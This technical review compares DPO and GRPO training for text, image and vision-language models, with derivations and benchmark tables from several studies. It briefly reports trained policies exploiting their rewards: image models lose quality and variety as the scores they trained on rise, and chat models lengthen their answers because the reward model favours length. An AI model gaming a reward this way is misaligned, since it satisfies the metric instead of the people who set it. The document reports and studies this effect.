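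They think the problem is that a picture's quality depends on all 576 image tokens together, so individual token probabilities barely distinguish a good picture from a bad one. They argue that more pairs would not help because each pair contributes almost no signal, but they acknowledge that they have not tested this.

Results published the year before by Tong and colleagues are strong evidence against this explanation. They also used offline DPO on Janus-Pro, with the same kind of image tokens, and the in-domain score rose by 15 to 19 points, so image tokens can't be a general barrier to DPO.

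A loss near $\log 2$ doesn't show that the pairs are uninformative either. Every DPO run starts there, and a policy that hardly moves will stay there whatever the pairs contain. Rao and Rachuri measured large gradients from individual image pairs, about 14 times the size of those from text pairs in the 7B model. But the gradients of successive image pairs pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and such updates mostly cancel out. Their average cosine similarity was 0.006, compared with 0.040 for text, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

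The number of pairs could explain the conflict, since averaging over many pairs brings out whatever direction they share. Tong and colleagues had 5,600 pairs, while Rao and Rachuri had 288. But Rao and Rachuri also trained for only 1,000 steps with one pair per step, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and updated mainly a small set of added weights. Larger batches or a higher learning rate might have moved the policy even with 288 pairs. The two groups also built their pairs differently. Tong and colleagues chose the best and worst of four images, while Rao and Rachuri used photographs or just two generated images. Rao and Rachuri tested the effect of pair count by comparing 150 pairs with 288, but that range is too narrow to show whether pair count explains the conflict. Training on 288 of the pairs from Tong and colleagues, with all other settings unchanged, would settle the question.

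The choice of measure matters less, but CLIP scores are not very sensitive. In *UniRL*, Mao, Yang and Shou (2025) improved Show-o, another model that generates images from tokens, by having it answer questions about its own pictures and training it on the answers. With SFT on the correct answers, its GenEval score rose from 60 to 77, but its CLIP score rose by only 0.6 on the scale that Rao and Rachuri use. Rao and Rachuri's comparison has a standard error of about 0.3, so they could only just have detected an improvement of that size.

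Mao and colleagues also list a GenEval score of 71 for Show-o after GRPO and 61 for HermesFlow, a version of Show-o that other researchers had trained with DPO. This isn't a fair comparison of the algorithms, because HermesFlow's training data came from a general image collection, whereas Mao and colleagues wrote their training prompts in GenEval's six categories. Their version of GRPO is also unusual because it gives every answer a positive weight and so never directly penalises a bad one.

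### DPO and GRPO without tokens

Many image generators start from random noise instead of generating tokens. A diffusion model removes the noise in a series of steps, and a flow-matching model follows a learned path from noise to an image. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) name both DPO and GRPO among the methods that recent progress in image generation depends on.

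Both losses need the probability of an output. In a diffusion model, each step adds some fresh random noise to a predicted image, so the step has a probability that a program can compute. Let $x_t$ be the noisy image before the step and $x_{t-1}$ the one after it. If the policy predicts $\mu_\theta$, the reference model predicts $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and the noise has standard deviation $s$, then

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}=\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

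The policy makes a step more probable by predicting closer to where the step actually went. DPO compares the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model for the chosen and rejected images. GRPO computes its ratio $\rho$ in the same way, but replaces the reference model with the policy that generated the images.

Flow-matching models normally add no noise during generation, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image, and the formula can't be applied because it needs randomness at each step. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise at each step and corrects the direction of travel so that the images at every stage keep the same overall distribution. *Linear-DPO* (2026) makes a similar change to derive a DPO loss for flow-matching models.

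Generating fresh samples takes these models a lot of computation. According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a single image takes dozens to hundreds of steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained on rough images made in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

### GRPO against DPO in a flow-matching model

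Liu, Liu and colleagues compared their method with offline and online DPO on two tasks, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. In the first task, the reward was PickScore, a model of human preferences. In the second, the prompts followed GenEval's templates, and fixed rules computed the reward from an object detector's output. For example, if the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds three, the counting reward is 0.75.

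GRPO did best on both tasks, and online DPO was second on the preference task. The paper reports the results as curves, without a table of final scores. The ranking is the opposite of the in-domain result for Janus-Pro, which is the closer comparison because the test prompts here resembled the training prompts.

All methods generated groups of the same size, and Liu, Liu and colleagues write that only the update rule differed. But they generated the images for online DPO with a copy of the policy that they refreshed only every 40 steps, so it was semi-online in the sense of Lanchantin and colleagues. DPO also trained on only the best and worst image of each group. Their GRPO runs used groups of 24, so DPO discarded 22 of every 24 images. On Janus-Pro, DPO's lead had already shrunk to less than a point with groups of 16, so group size may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.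 DPO training could also collapse when $\beta$ was too small.

### What the image rewards leave out

Like the judge models for charts, image rewards can miss what matters to a viewer, which affects how to read any comparison based on them. Liu, Liu and colleagues found this when they trained a model with GRPO on the GenEval task, with and without the KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 63 to 95 per cent in both cases. But image quality, scored by a separate model, fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it. In the preference task, removing the penalty left the quality scores unchanged, but the policy produced nearly the same picture from different starting noise.

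Scores that a method did not train on are therefore essential. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports several such scores for FLUX.1 dev, another flow-matching model, after training with HPS as the reward. Offline DPO used 20,000 pairs of the model's own images, labelled using HPS. DanceGRPO, MixGRPO and PrefGRPO are variants of GRPO for image models.

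| Training | HPS (the reward) | ImageReward | CLIP | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 1.089 | 0.388 | 3.520 |
| Offline DPO | 0.318 | 1.177 | 0.393 | 3.528 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.326 | 1.135 | 0.375 | 3.476 |
| Online DPO | 0.338 | 1.185 | 0.379 | 3.507 |
| PrefGRPO | 0.346 | 1.172 | 0.378 | 3.486 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.155 | 0.361 | 3.379 |
| MixGRPO | 0.361 | 1.201 | 0.346 | 3.401 |

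Three of the four GRPO variants scored higher on HPS than either DPO run. Offline DPO barely raised HPS, but it was the only method in the table that didn't lower the CLIP and UnifiedReward scores. On Janus-Pro, DPO had made the larger gains on the training task and GRPO had kept more of the model's other abilities. The two methods have swapped places, which suggests that the trade-off comes mainly from how hard a run pushes on its reward. (The two tests of side effects aren't quite the same, because Tong and colleagues changed the prompts and Tan and colleagues changed the scoring model.)

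A fairer comparison would stop both methods at the same HPS score. Online DPO and PrefGRPO come closest, at 0.338 and 0.346, and their other scores are almost equal. Tan and colleagues also had a vision-language model grade visible flaws, such as harsh edges and irrelevant details, from 0 (none) to 5. Online DPO and PrefGRPO were again close, at 1.74 and 1.84, compared with 0.66 for the original model. DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, which reached higher HPS scores, had flaw scores of 2.04 and 2.21. Online DPO's listed training time was also shorter, at 373 seconds compared with 665 for DanceGRPO.

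## Fresh samples or a different loss function

In the chart-to-code and CAD comparisons, GRPO trained on answers that the policy had just written, while DPO trained on stored ones. Either the loss or the samples could explain why GRPO did better. Mathematically, with right-or-wrong rewards, both methods push the policy along the same kind of difference between right and wrong answers, so the loss may matter less than the two names imply. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested this directly on mathematics and chat, and found that DPO on fresh answers did about as well as GRPO, while DPO on stored answers fell well behind both.

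### GRPO's step when answers are right or wrong

Suppose the policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt and $k$ of them are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $d=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by $d$ gives two possible advantages:

$$\hat A_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-k/G}{d}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{-k/G}{d}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

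Let $g_i$ be the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO moves the parameters along the average of $\hat A_i g_i$ over the group. The $k$ right answers together contribute $k\hat A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ times their mean gradient. The wrong answers contribute the same number times theirs, with a minus sign. The whole step is therefore

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i g_i=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}}\right).$$

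Bay and Yearick prove this identity and point out that the factor in front is the group's standard deviation, the same number that GRPO divides by to get the advantages. (The original GRPO loss also divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length. That changes $g_i$ but not the rest of the argument.)

For a group of eight, the factor is 0.5 with four right answers, 0.33 with one and 0 with none. A single right answer has a large advantage (2.65), but the prompt as a whole still moves the policy less than an evenly split one. Dr. GRPO skips the division by $d$, so its factor is the square of this one (0.25, 0.11 and 0), which gives hard prompts even less influence.

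### The same difference in DPO

For one pair, a DPO training step moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(g_w-g_l\right),\qquad m=\beta h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta h_\theta(x,y_l),$$

where $m$ is the margin inside the DPO loss. At the start of training $m=0$, so with $\beta=0.1$ every pair has a weight of 0.05. If DPO trains on every right–wrong pair in the group at that moment, the steps average to $0.05\,(\bar g_{\text{right}}-\bar g_{\text{wrong}})$, which is exactly GRPO's direction. One randomly chosen right answer paired with one randomly chosen wrong answer gives the same direction on average, with more noise.

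The methods weight prompts differently. GRPO gives an evenly split group more influence than a lopsided one, while DPO starts by giving the same weight to every prompt that yields a pair. DPO's weight then shrinks as the margin grows, and at a margin of 3 it is 0.0047, less than a tenth of its starting value. GRPO has no similar limit except the KL penalty, if one is used. If a developer replaces DPO's reference model with the current policy, all the margins return to zero and every pair regains its full weight.

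*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* concludes from a similar derivation that DPO "preserves the same optimization direction as GRPO". I think that is too strong. When margins differ between pairs, DPO weights the pairwise differences differently than GRPO does, so their sums can point in different directions.

### Where graded rewards break the match

With graded rewards, how GRPO treats a pair of answers depends on the other answers in the group. If the group contains only answers A and B, with rewards of 0 and 1, B is above the group average. Adding C and D, with rewards of 2 and 3, puts B below the average.

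| Answer | Reward | Advantage in a group of A and B | Advantage in a group of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | −1.34 |
| B | 1 | +1 | −0.45 |
| C | 2 | – | +0.45 |
| D | 3 | – | +1.34 |

The gap between A and B falls from 2.0 to 0.89, although neither answer nor its reward has changed. B also goes from being reinforced to being penalised. The DPO loss on the pair is the same in both cases because it depends only on those two answers. A stored pair therefore doesn't include the scores of the rest of the group, which GRPO uses.

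Training DPO on all six pairs supplies some of it. Counting each answer's wins minus its losses gives −3, −1, +1 and +3, the same proportions as GRPO's advantages. The proportions match only because the rewards are evenly spaced. If D scored 10 instead of 3, the advantages would be −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and +1.70, but the wins and losses would not change. GRPO would then push C down and DPO would push it up. Which is better depends on whether the size of the rewards is meaningful. It probably is when the reward measures the overlap between two CAD shapes, but a judge model's 10 may just be an erratic score.

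Rewards for charts, CAD programs and partly satisfied constraints are graded, so the two losses may not match closely for these outputs, even when both train on the same fresh answers.

### GRPO with two answers

If GRPO mainly contrasts right and wrong answers, two answers per prompt should be enough. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the step is $\tfrac12(g_w-g_l)$. This is a DPO step on a fresh pair, with a constant weight in place of $\beta\sigma(-m)$.

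A group of two gives a crude estimate of how often the policy succeeds, but the errors average out over many groups. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on the prompt. A right answer gets +1 if the other answer is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise, so its average advantage is $1-p$. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer's average advantage is $-p$. Ordinary GRPO with a very large group would give these averages divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Two-answer GRPO therefore weights prompts much as Dr. GRPO does.

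Wu and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and compared groups of two answers with groups of 16. The smaller groups used an eighth of the generated answers and 21 per cent of the training time, and retained 98.1 per cent of the average score. That percentage somewhat overstates the result because it includes what the models could do before training. Averaged over the five benchmarks and all the training runs, the share of problems solved per attempt was 22.4 per cent before training, 38.3 with groups of two and 39.4 with groups of 16. Groups of two therefore achieved about 94 per cent of the improvement that groups of 16 did.

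Two answers per prompt may be too few for hard prompts. When the policy succeeds one time in twenty, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer less than 10 per cent of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends two answers mainly for prompts with success rates between 30 and 70 per cent. The calculations by Bay and Yearick support larger groups for hard prompts. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, eight answers give on average 93 per cent of the step that a very large group would give. On a prompt that it solves one time in twenty, eight answers give 54 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 69 answers.

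Wu and colleagues reply that eight groups of two, spread over training, are at least as likely to contain a success as one group of 16, as long as the policy doesn't get worse in between. This is correct when the total number of answers is the same, but in their main runs the groups of two generated 150,000 answers and the groups of 16 generated 1.2 million. The results on AIME 2025, the hardest of the five benchmarks, are mixed. After training on the same set of problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 47 per cent of the questions at least once in 32 attempts with groups of two and 56 per cent with groups of 16. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 39 per cent with groups of two and 34 per cent with groups of 16.

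They also found groups of two effective on programming tasks and on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, but they show these results only as training curves. The geometry task is multimodal, at least in its input. Together, the results suggest that GRPO learns mostly from the contrast between better and worse responses. The paper does not compare GRPO with DPO, although its subtitle calls GRPO "secretly DPO", and its analysis leaves graded rewards to future work.

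### Meta's comparison on mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues varied the loss and the freshness of the answers separately. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, which has about 260,000 after filtering, and used a program to compare each final answer with the known one. For DPO, they paired a random right answer with a random wrong one. Like Dr. GRPO, their version of GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation or the answer's length. With GRPO, they made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. These conditions are close to those of the derivation above.

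The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of problems, averaged over 50 attempts per problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, new parameters every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, new parameters every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
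| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The NuminaMath test set is the most informative of the three because it has 1,980 problems. Online DPO leads offline DPO there by 3.2 points, or about four standard errors, and leads GRPO by 0.8 points, or about one. On Math500, offline DPO achieved only a little over half of online DPO's improvement. So the freshness of the answers made a clear difference and the loss did not. (The standard errors come from repeated attempts at the problems, not from repeated training runs, which the team doesn't report.)

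Sampling every 100 updates worked as well as sampling at every update. With 64 prompts per batch, the generating model can therefore be up to about 6,400 prompts out of date without visibly hurting results. Sampling less often also allows the answers for the next 100 updates to be generated in parallel while training continues. The team left open whether GRPO tolerates a similar delay. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) proposes handling older answers by restraining the policy updates and deliberately shaping the data that the policy trains on.

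Some of the gain over offline DPO on mathematics could come from replacing the reference model. The semi-online and online DPO runs replaced theirs whenever they updated the generating model, which restored the full weight of every pair, while the offline run kept its original reference model throughout. The chat experiment below does not have this problem.

Group size had a larger effect than the choice between online DPO and GRPO. GRPO scored 58.1 on Math500 with eight answers per prompt, 55.7 with four and 57.6 with 12. The results of Wu and colleagues look more favourable to small groups, but Wu and colleagues compensated for the smaller groups by putting more prompts in each batch. If Lanchantin and colleagues did not, their groups of four also meant half as many answers per update as their groups of eight.

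For DPO, however, using every right–wrong pair in the group (GroupDPO) did not substantially change the results compared with using one random pair. The derivation gives a reason to expect this, since a random pair already gives the right direction on average and additional pairs only reduce noise. Adding a small multiple of the GRPO loss to GroupDPO made no substantial difference either.

### Chat answers scored by a reward model

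For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers. GRPO used the scores directly, and DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, and on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

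| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | ArenaHard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | ArenaHard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

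(The paper prints the two middle columns under each other's headings. Another of its tables repeats some of the GPT-4o scores with the right labels, which settles the order. The gains over offline DPO that the text gives, 56.6 per cent on AlpacaEval and 45.6 per cent on ArenaHard, become 57.6 and 44.4.)

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points. The reference model stayed fixed in all the DPO runs on chat, so the gap here comes from the new answers. But the offline run was at a particular disadvantage because, in 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, it would go through the same 1,000 pairs 48 times, while the online run would use 48 different pairs for each prompt. The gap might be smaller with more prompts and fewer passes.

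The comparison between online DPO and GRPO is less clear. Online DPO scored higher in three columns, and its 7.9-point lead on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 is about five standard errors. But on ArenaHard, online DPO led by 5.1 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, while GRPO led by 3.9 with GPT-4o, and both gaps are larger than the stated uncertainty. I would conclude only that GRPO has no general advantage when the reward comes from a model, not that DPO is the better method for chat.

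Sampling every 100 updates worked on mathematics but was too unstable with the chat settings, under which the policy passes through all the prompts in about 32 updates. The sampling interval therefore has to be tuned for each task.

### Mixing checked and judged rewards

Rewards for structured output often combine a checker with a judge model. Lanchantin and colleagues tested a related combination by training one policy on both sets of prompts, with the answer checker for mathematics and the reward model for chat. They did this only with online DPO because they had limited computing resources.

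| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |

Training on chat alone lowered the policy's mathematics score by 12 points, and training on chat last erased the whole gain from the mathematics stage. Training on both at once kept nearly all of the gain on each. DPO can evidently learn from both kinds of feedback in the same batch. However, each prompt in this experiment had only one kind of reward, while a chart script that must both run and look right needs two on the same answer.

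### How the runs became unstable

Lanchantin and colleagues frequently saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, although DPO is often recommended as the more stable method. It helped to raise epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides each parameter's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical recent size plus epsilon. If a gradient stays around $10^{-6}$ and epsilon is $10^{-8}$, the ratio is 0.99, so this tiny gradient produces an almost full-sized update. Raising epsilon to $10^{-4}$ reduces the ratio to 0.01. The team suspects that the lower setting turns noise into large updates where the loss is nearly flat. They used $10^{-4}$ for both DPO and GRPO on mathematics. A larger epsilon slows training, which a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping can offset.

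Online DPO on mathematics also needed a regularly updated reference model. Without one, answers became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Early in training, the policy's shorter answers were more often right than its longer ones, so the chosen answers tended to be short, and the policy seems to have learned to shorten its answers far too much. GRPO kept a fixed reference model on the same problems and still reached 58.1 per cent on Math500, although the version that divides by answer length was less stable.

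On mathematics, GRPO, online DPO and semi-online DPO all sharply reduced the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how undecided the policy is about each token. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but the team measured entropy on the sampled answers, which in that run all came from the original model, so the measurement could not have detected one. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably keep it stable. Low entropy makes a policy's answers to a prompt more alike, so fewer groups contain both right and wrong answers for either method to learn from. Because entropy also fell under online DPO, online training rather than GRPO's loss may explain why Casey and colleagues got less varied CAD constraints from GRPO than from two rounds of DPO.

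On chat, entropy fell less, but answers grew longer in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model scores long answers higher. To address this, the team chose the saved model with the best length-corrected reward. Alternatives include a length penalty during training or a less biased reward model. Developers who use a judge model for charts or images should expect the policy to exploit similar biases with either DPO or GRPO.

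All of these runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and none produced JSON, SQL, CAD programs or images. The work of Yamashita and colleagues on Python problems and constraints is the closest equivalent for output that a program must run or check, because *ExCoT* did not compare its on-policy rounds with a GRPO run.

### Later results on long answers

Some results from 2026 are less favourable to DPO. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) compares three ways of training models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. All three began with SFT on about 80,000 solutions and then used the same pool of roughly 10,000 prompts. Ordinary DPO paired whole answers that reached the correct result with ones that didn't. Step-DPO paired two possible next steps of the same partial solution. GRPO rewarded correct results.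 The scores are averages over four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic.

| Starting model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.0 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.4 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 59.1 | 60.0 |

Whole-answer DPO trailed GRPO by 6 to 8 points on every model, even though it used new samples from the policy in each of four rounds. This conflicts with the near-tie at Meta, but several features of the setup could each account for part of the gap. Four rounds are probably far fewer than even Meta's semi-online schedule had, and old pairs stayed in the training data after each round. The two methods had equal prompt budgets but unequal numbers of samples. Four rounds of about 3,000 prompts with four answers each come to 48,000 answers for DPO, while four passes over the whole pool would give GRPO about 157,000. The learning rate was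 20 times as high for DPO, and the length limit was 8,192 tokens for DPO and 4,096 for GRPO. Xiong and colleagues also chose the GRPO model by its validation score and mention no such selection for DPO.

Step-DPO nearly closed the gap between whole-answer DPO and GRPO. It scored each step by using eight trial completions to estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that step would end correctly. It kept a pair only if the better step's chance was at least about 1.5 times the worse step's. These pairs identify where a solution went wrong, which neither whole-answer DPO nor GRPO can do, but the trial completions add a lot of computation. The result shows that a pairwise loss can nearly match GRPO on long answers when the pairs are more informative. It doesn't explain why whole-answer DPO fell behind GRPO, whose reward was just as coarse.

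*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* reports a similar pattern for a model that plans which tools to call, such as a web search or a Python program. Trained with DPO on pairs of complete attempts, the model solved 21.3 per cent of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, compared with 33.1 per cent for a GRPO method called Flow-GRPO (unrelated to the image method of the same name). Adding comparisons between individual steps raised the DPO score to 36.2 per cent. The pairs came from fresh attempts by the current policy, so stale samples can't explain the initial 21.3 per cent.

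The way the team chose the pairs might help explain the result. They scored each of four attempts by whether its answer was right, minus up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length, and paired the best with the worst. If all four attempts are wrong, one still becomes the chosen answer because it was shorter or used fewer tools, and DPO treats that pair like one with a right and a wrong answer. GRPO, with a reward only for right answers, would learn nothing from the same group. But the step-level version also used these pairs and did well, so they can't be the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether the team retrained the GRPO baseline or took its scores from the earlier paper.

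## Preference training first, reinforcement learning second

A developer can use both preference pairs and group-based training. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open vision-language models, which answer questions about images, first on stored preference pairs and then with a close relative of GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this sequence beat either method alone and took about half the GPU hours of their longest run with the group-based method alone. The two gains add up, so the results don't show that the preference stage made the later stage more effective.

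### MPO, the preference stage

The preference stage uses Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*. MPO adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}}+w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{generation}},$$

where the $w$s are weights. The quality term looks at each answer separately. It takes $\beta$ times the log-ratio as the answer's score, and pushes chosen answers above a threshold $\delta$ and rejected ones below it. The generation term is an SFT loss on the chosen answer.

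Plain DPO gives the same loss when the chosen and rejected answers have log-ratios of +2 and −3 as when they have −1 and −6. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the quality term's loss on the chosen answer is 0.598 in the first case and 0.744 in the second. But $\delta$ is a moving average of recent scores, so it falls if all answers become less probable together. Once it reaches the midpoint of the two scores, the chosen answer's score is 0.25 above it in both cases, and the quality loss is the same too. Only the generation term reliably counteracts this shared drop in probability.

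When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO alone on a large set of preference pairs, it could become repetitive and fail to give sensible reasoning. Adding an SFT term to DPO and its variants improved step-by-step answers every time. Replacing the reference model every few steps made those answers worse, but Lanchantin and colleagues needed to replace it regularly for online DPO on mathematics. The results may differ because the model in Lanchantin's experiments also generated new answers as it trained.

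MPO's rejected answers matter too. On M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions about images, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.0 per cent before training, 67.8 after SFT on the chosen answers alone, and 79.2 after MPO. Some of the training questions came from M3CoT, so this is an in-domain result. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark with images, the scores were 56.8, 64.2 and 67.0.

A program can build most of the preference pairs without human labels. For questions with a known answer, it pairs a correct solution with one that is wrong or has no clear final answer. For open-ended questions, it cuts a sampled answer in half and has the model finish it without seeing the image. The original answer becomes the chosen one, and the version finished without the image, which tends to contain more invented details, becomes the rejected one.

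### GSPO, the group-based stage

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed the other method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO). It computes advantages exactly as GRPO does, but GRPO clips individual tokens and GSPO clips whole answers. Its ratio for answer $y_i$ is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of GRPO's token ratios.

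Suppose a good answer has 100 tokens, and an update has made one of them 50 per cent more probable and left the rest unchanged. Zheng and colleagues used an upper limit of 1.27 on the ratio for GRPO, so clipping removes that token's contribution and keeps the other 99. The GSPO ratio for the whole answer is $1.5^{1/100}=1.004$. This exceeds their upper limit of 1.0004 for GSPO, so clipping removes all 100 tokens from the update. If the program makes only one update per batch, all the ratios are 1 and the two methods take the same step, apart from any KL penalty.

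Zheng and colleagues designed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed about 10 per cent of the experts active for the same answer, which made GRPO's token ratios fluctuate sharply. GSPO trained this model properly without the workaround that GRPO needed. Yao et al. later trained a model of the same type with and without $s_i$ as a weight on each answer, and the learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably comes from clipping whole answers.

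### Scores after each stage

Wang, Gao and colleagues used about 200,000 stored pairs for MPO, then about 70,000 prompts for GSPO, a sequence they call Cascade RL. The scores below are averages over seven image-based benchmarks of mathematics, logic and subject knowledge. In the names of the two mixture-of-experts models, the number after "A" is the number of parameters active for each token, in billions.

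| Model | After SFT | After MPO | After MPO and GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 |
| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| 30B-A3B | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| 241B-A28B | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 |

Both stages helped at every size. MPO added 2.8 points on average and GSPO another 5.1. The paper's text gives MPO's largest gain as 3.5 points, but the 38B model gained 3.7. All the models trained on the same stored pairs, so most of them can't have written the answers in those pairs. Pairs from other models worked here, perhaps because of the generation term, though they did little or no good in several of the experiments on constraints and SQL.

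The paper's headline improvement of 16.0 points over the previous generation compares the finished 8B model with InternVL3-8B, which scored 44.3. The newer model, which has a different underlying language model and more reasoning examples in its SFT data, was already 9.3 points ahead after SFT. Cascade RL added only the remaining 6.7 points.

### Cost per point gained

Only for the 8B model did Wang, Gao and colleagues also run GSPO without MPO. An episode is one pass over the training data.

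| Training after SFT | GPU hours | Average score | Gain over SFT | Gain per 1,000 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 | – | – |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| GSPO, one episode | 5,500 | 57.3 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| GSPO, two episodes | 11,000 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 | 6.7 | 1.16 |

MPO gained 13 times as much per GPU hour as one episode of GSPO. The more useful comparison is between two ways of improving on that episode: running MPO beforehand adds 3.0 points and takes 300 GPU hours, while a second episode adds 0.9 points and takes 5,500.

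The 300 hours probably don't include writing and checking the answers, because the team reused an existing dataset. GSPO has to generate its answers during training. On Janus-Pro, where DPO's time included generating the images, DPO and GRPO took about the same time. A developer without ready-made pairs would need more GPU hours for MPO, but could use about 3,700 making the pairs before MPO's gain per hour fell to that of one GSPO episode.

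The individual benchmarks show how solid these differences are.

| Benchmark | SFT | MPO | GSPO, one episode | GSPO, two episodes | MPO, then GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 68.1 | 71.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| MathVista | 74.2 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| MathVision | 46.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| MathVerse | 55.8 | 54.8 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| DynaMath | 30.7 | 33.1 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 37.7 |
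| WeMath | 46.0 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| LogicVista | 53.9 | 58.6 | 54.8 | 57.0 | 57.3 |

MPO followed by GSPO beat two episodes of GSPO alone on all seven benchmarks, so its 2.1-point lead is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of questions. One episode of GSPO averaged one point higher than MPO but scored lower on two benchmarks, so the results are too close to rank the two methods. The paper reports no repeated training runs for any of these comparisons.

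The two stages also improved different abilities. MPO raised scores on LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning, by an average of 3.4 points across the eight model sizes. GSPO then lowered them for five of the eight models. On WeMath, a mathematics test, MPO added 2.8 points and GSPO added 10.4.

### Does MPO make GSPO work better?

Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that running MPO before GSPO helps. They say that MPO ensures the policy starts GSPO with good answers, and that stronger models train more stably and reach a higher score in fewer steps.

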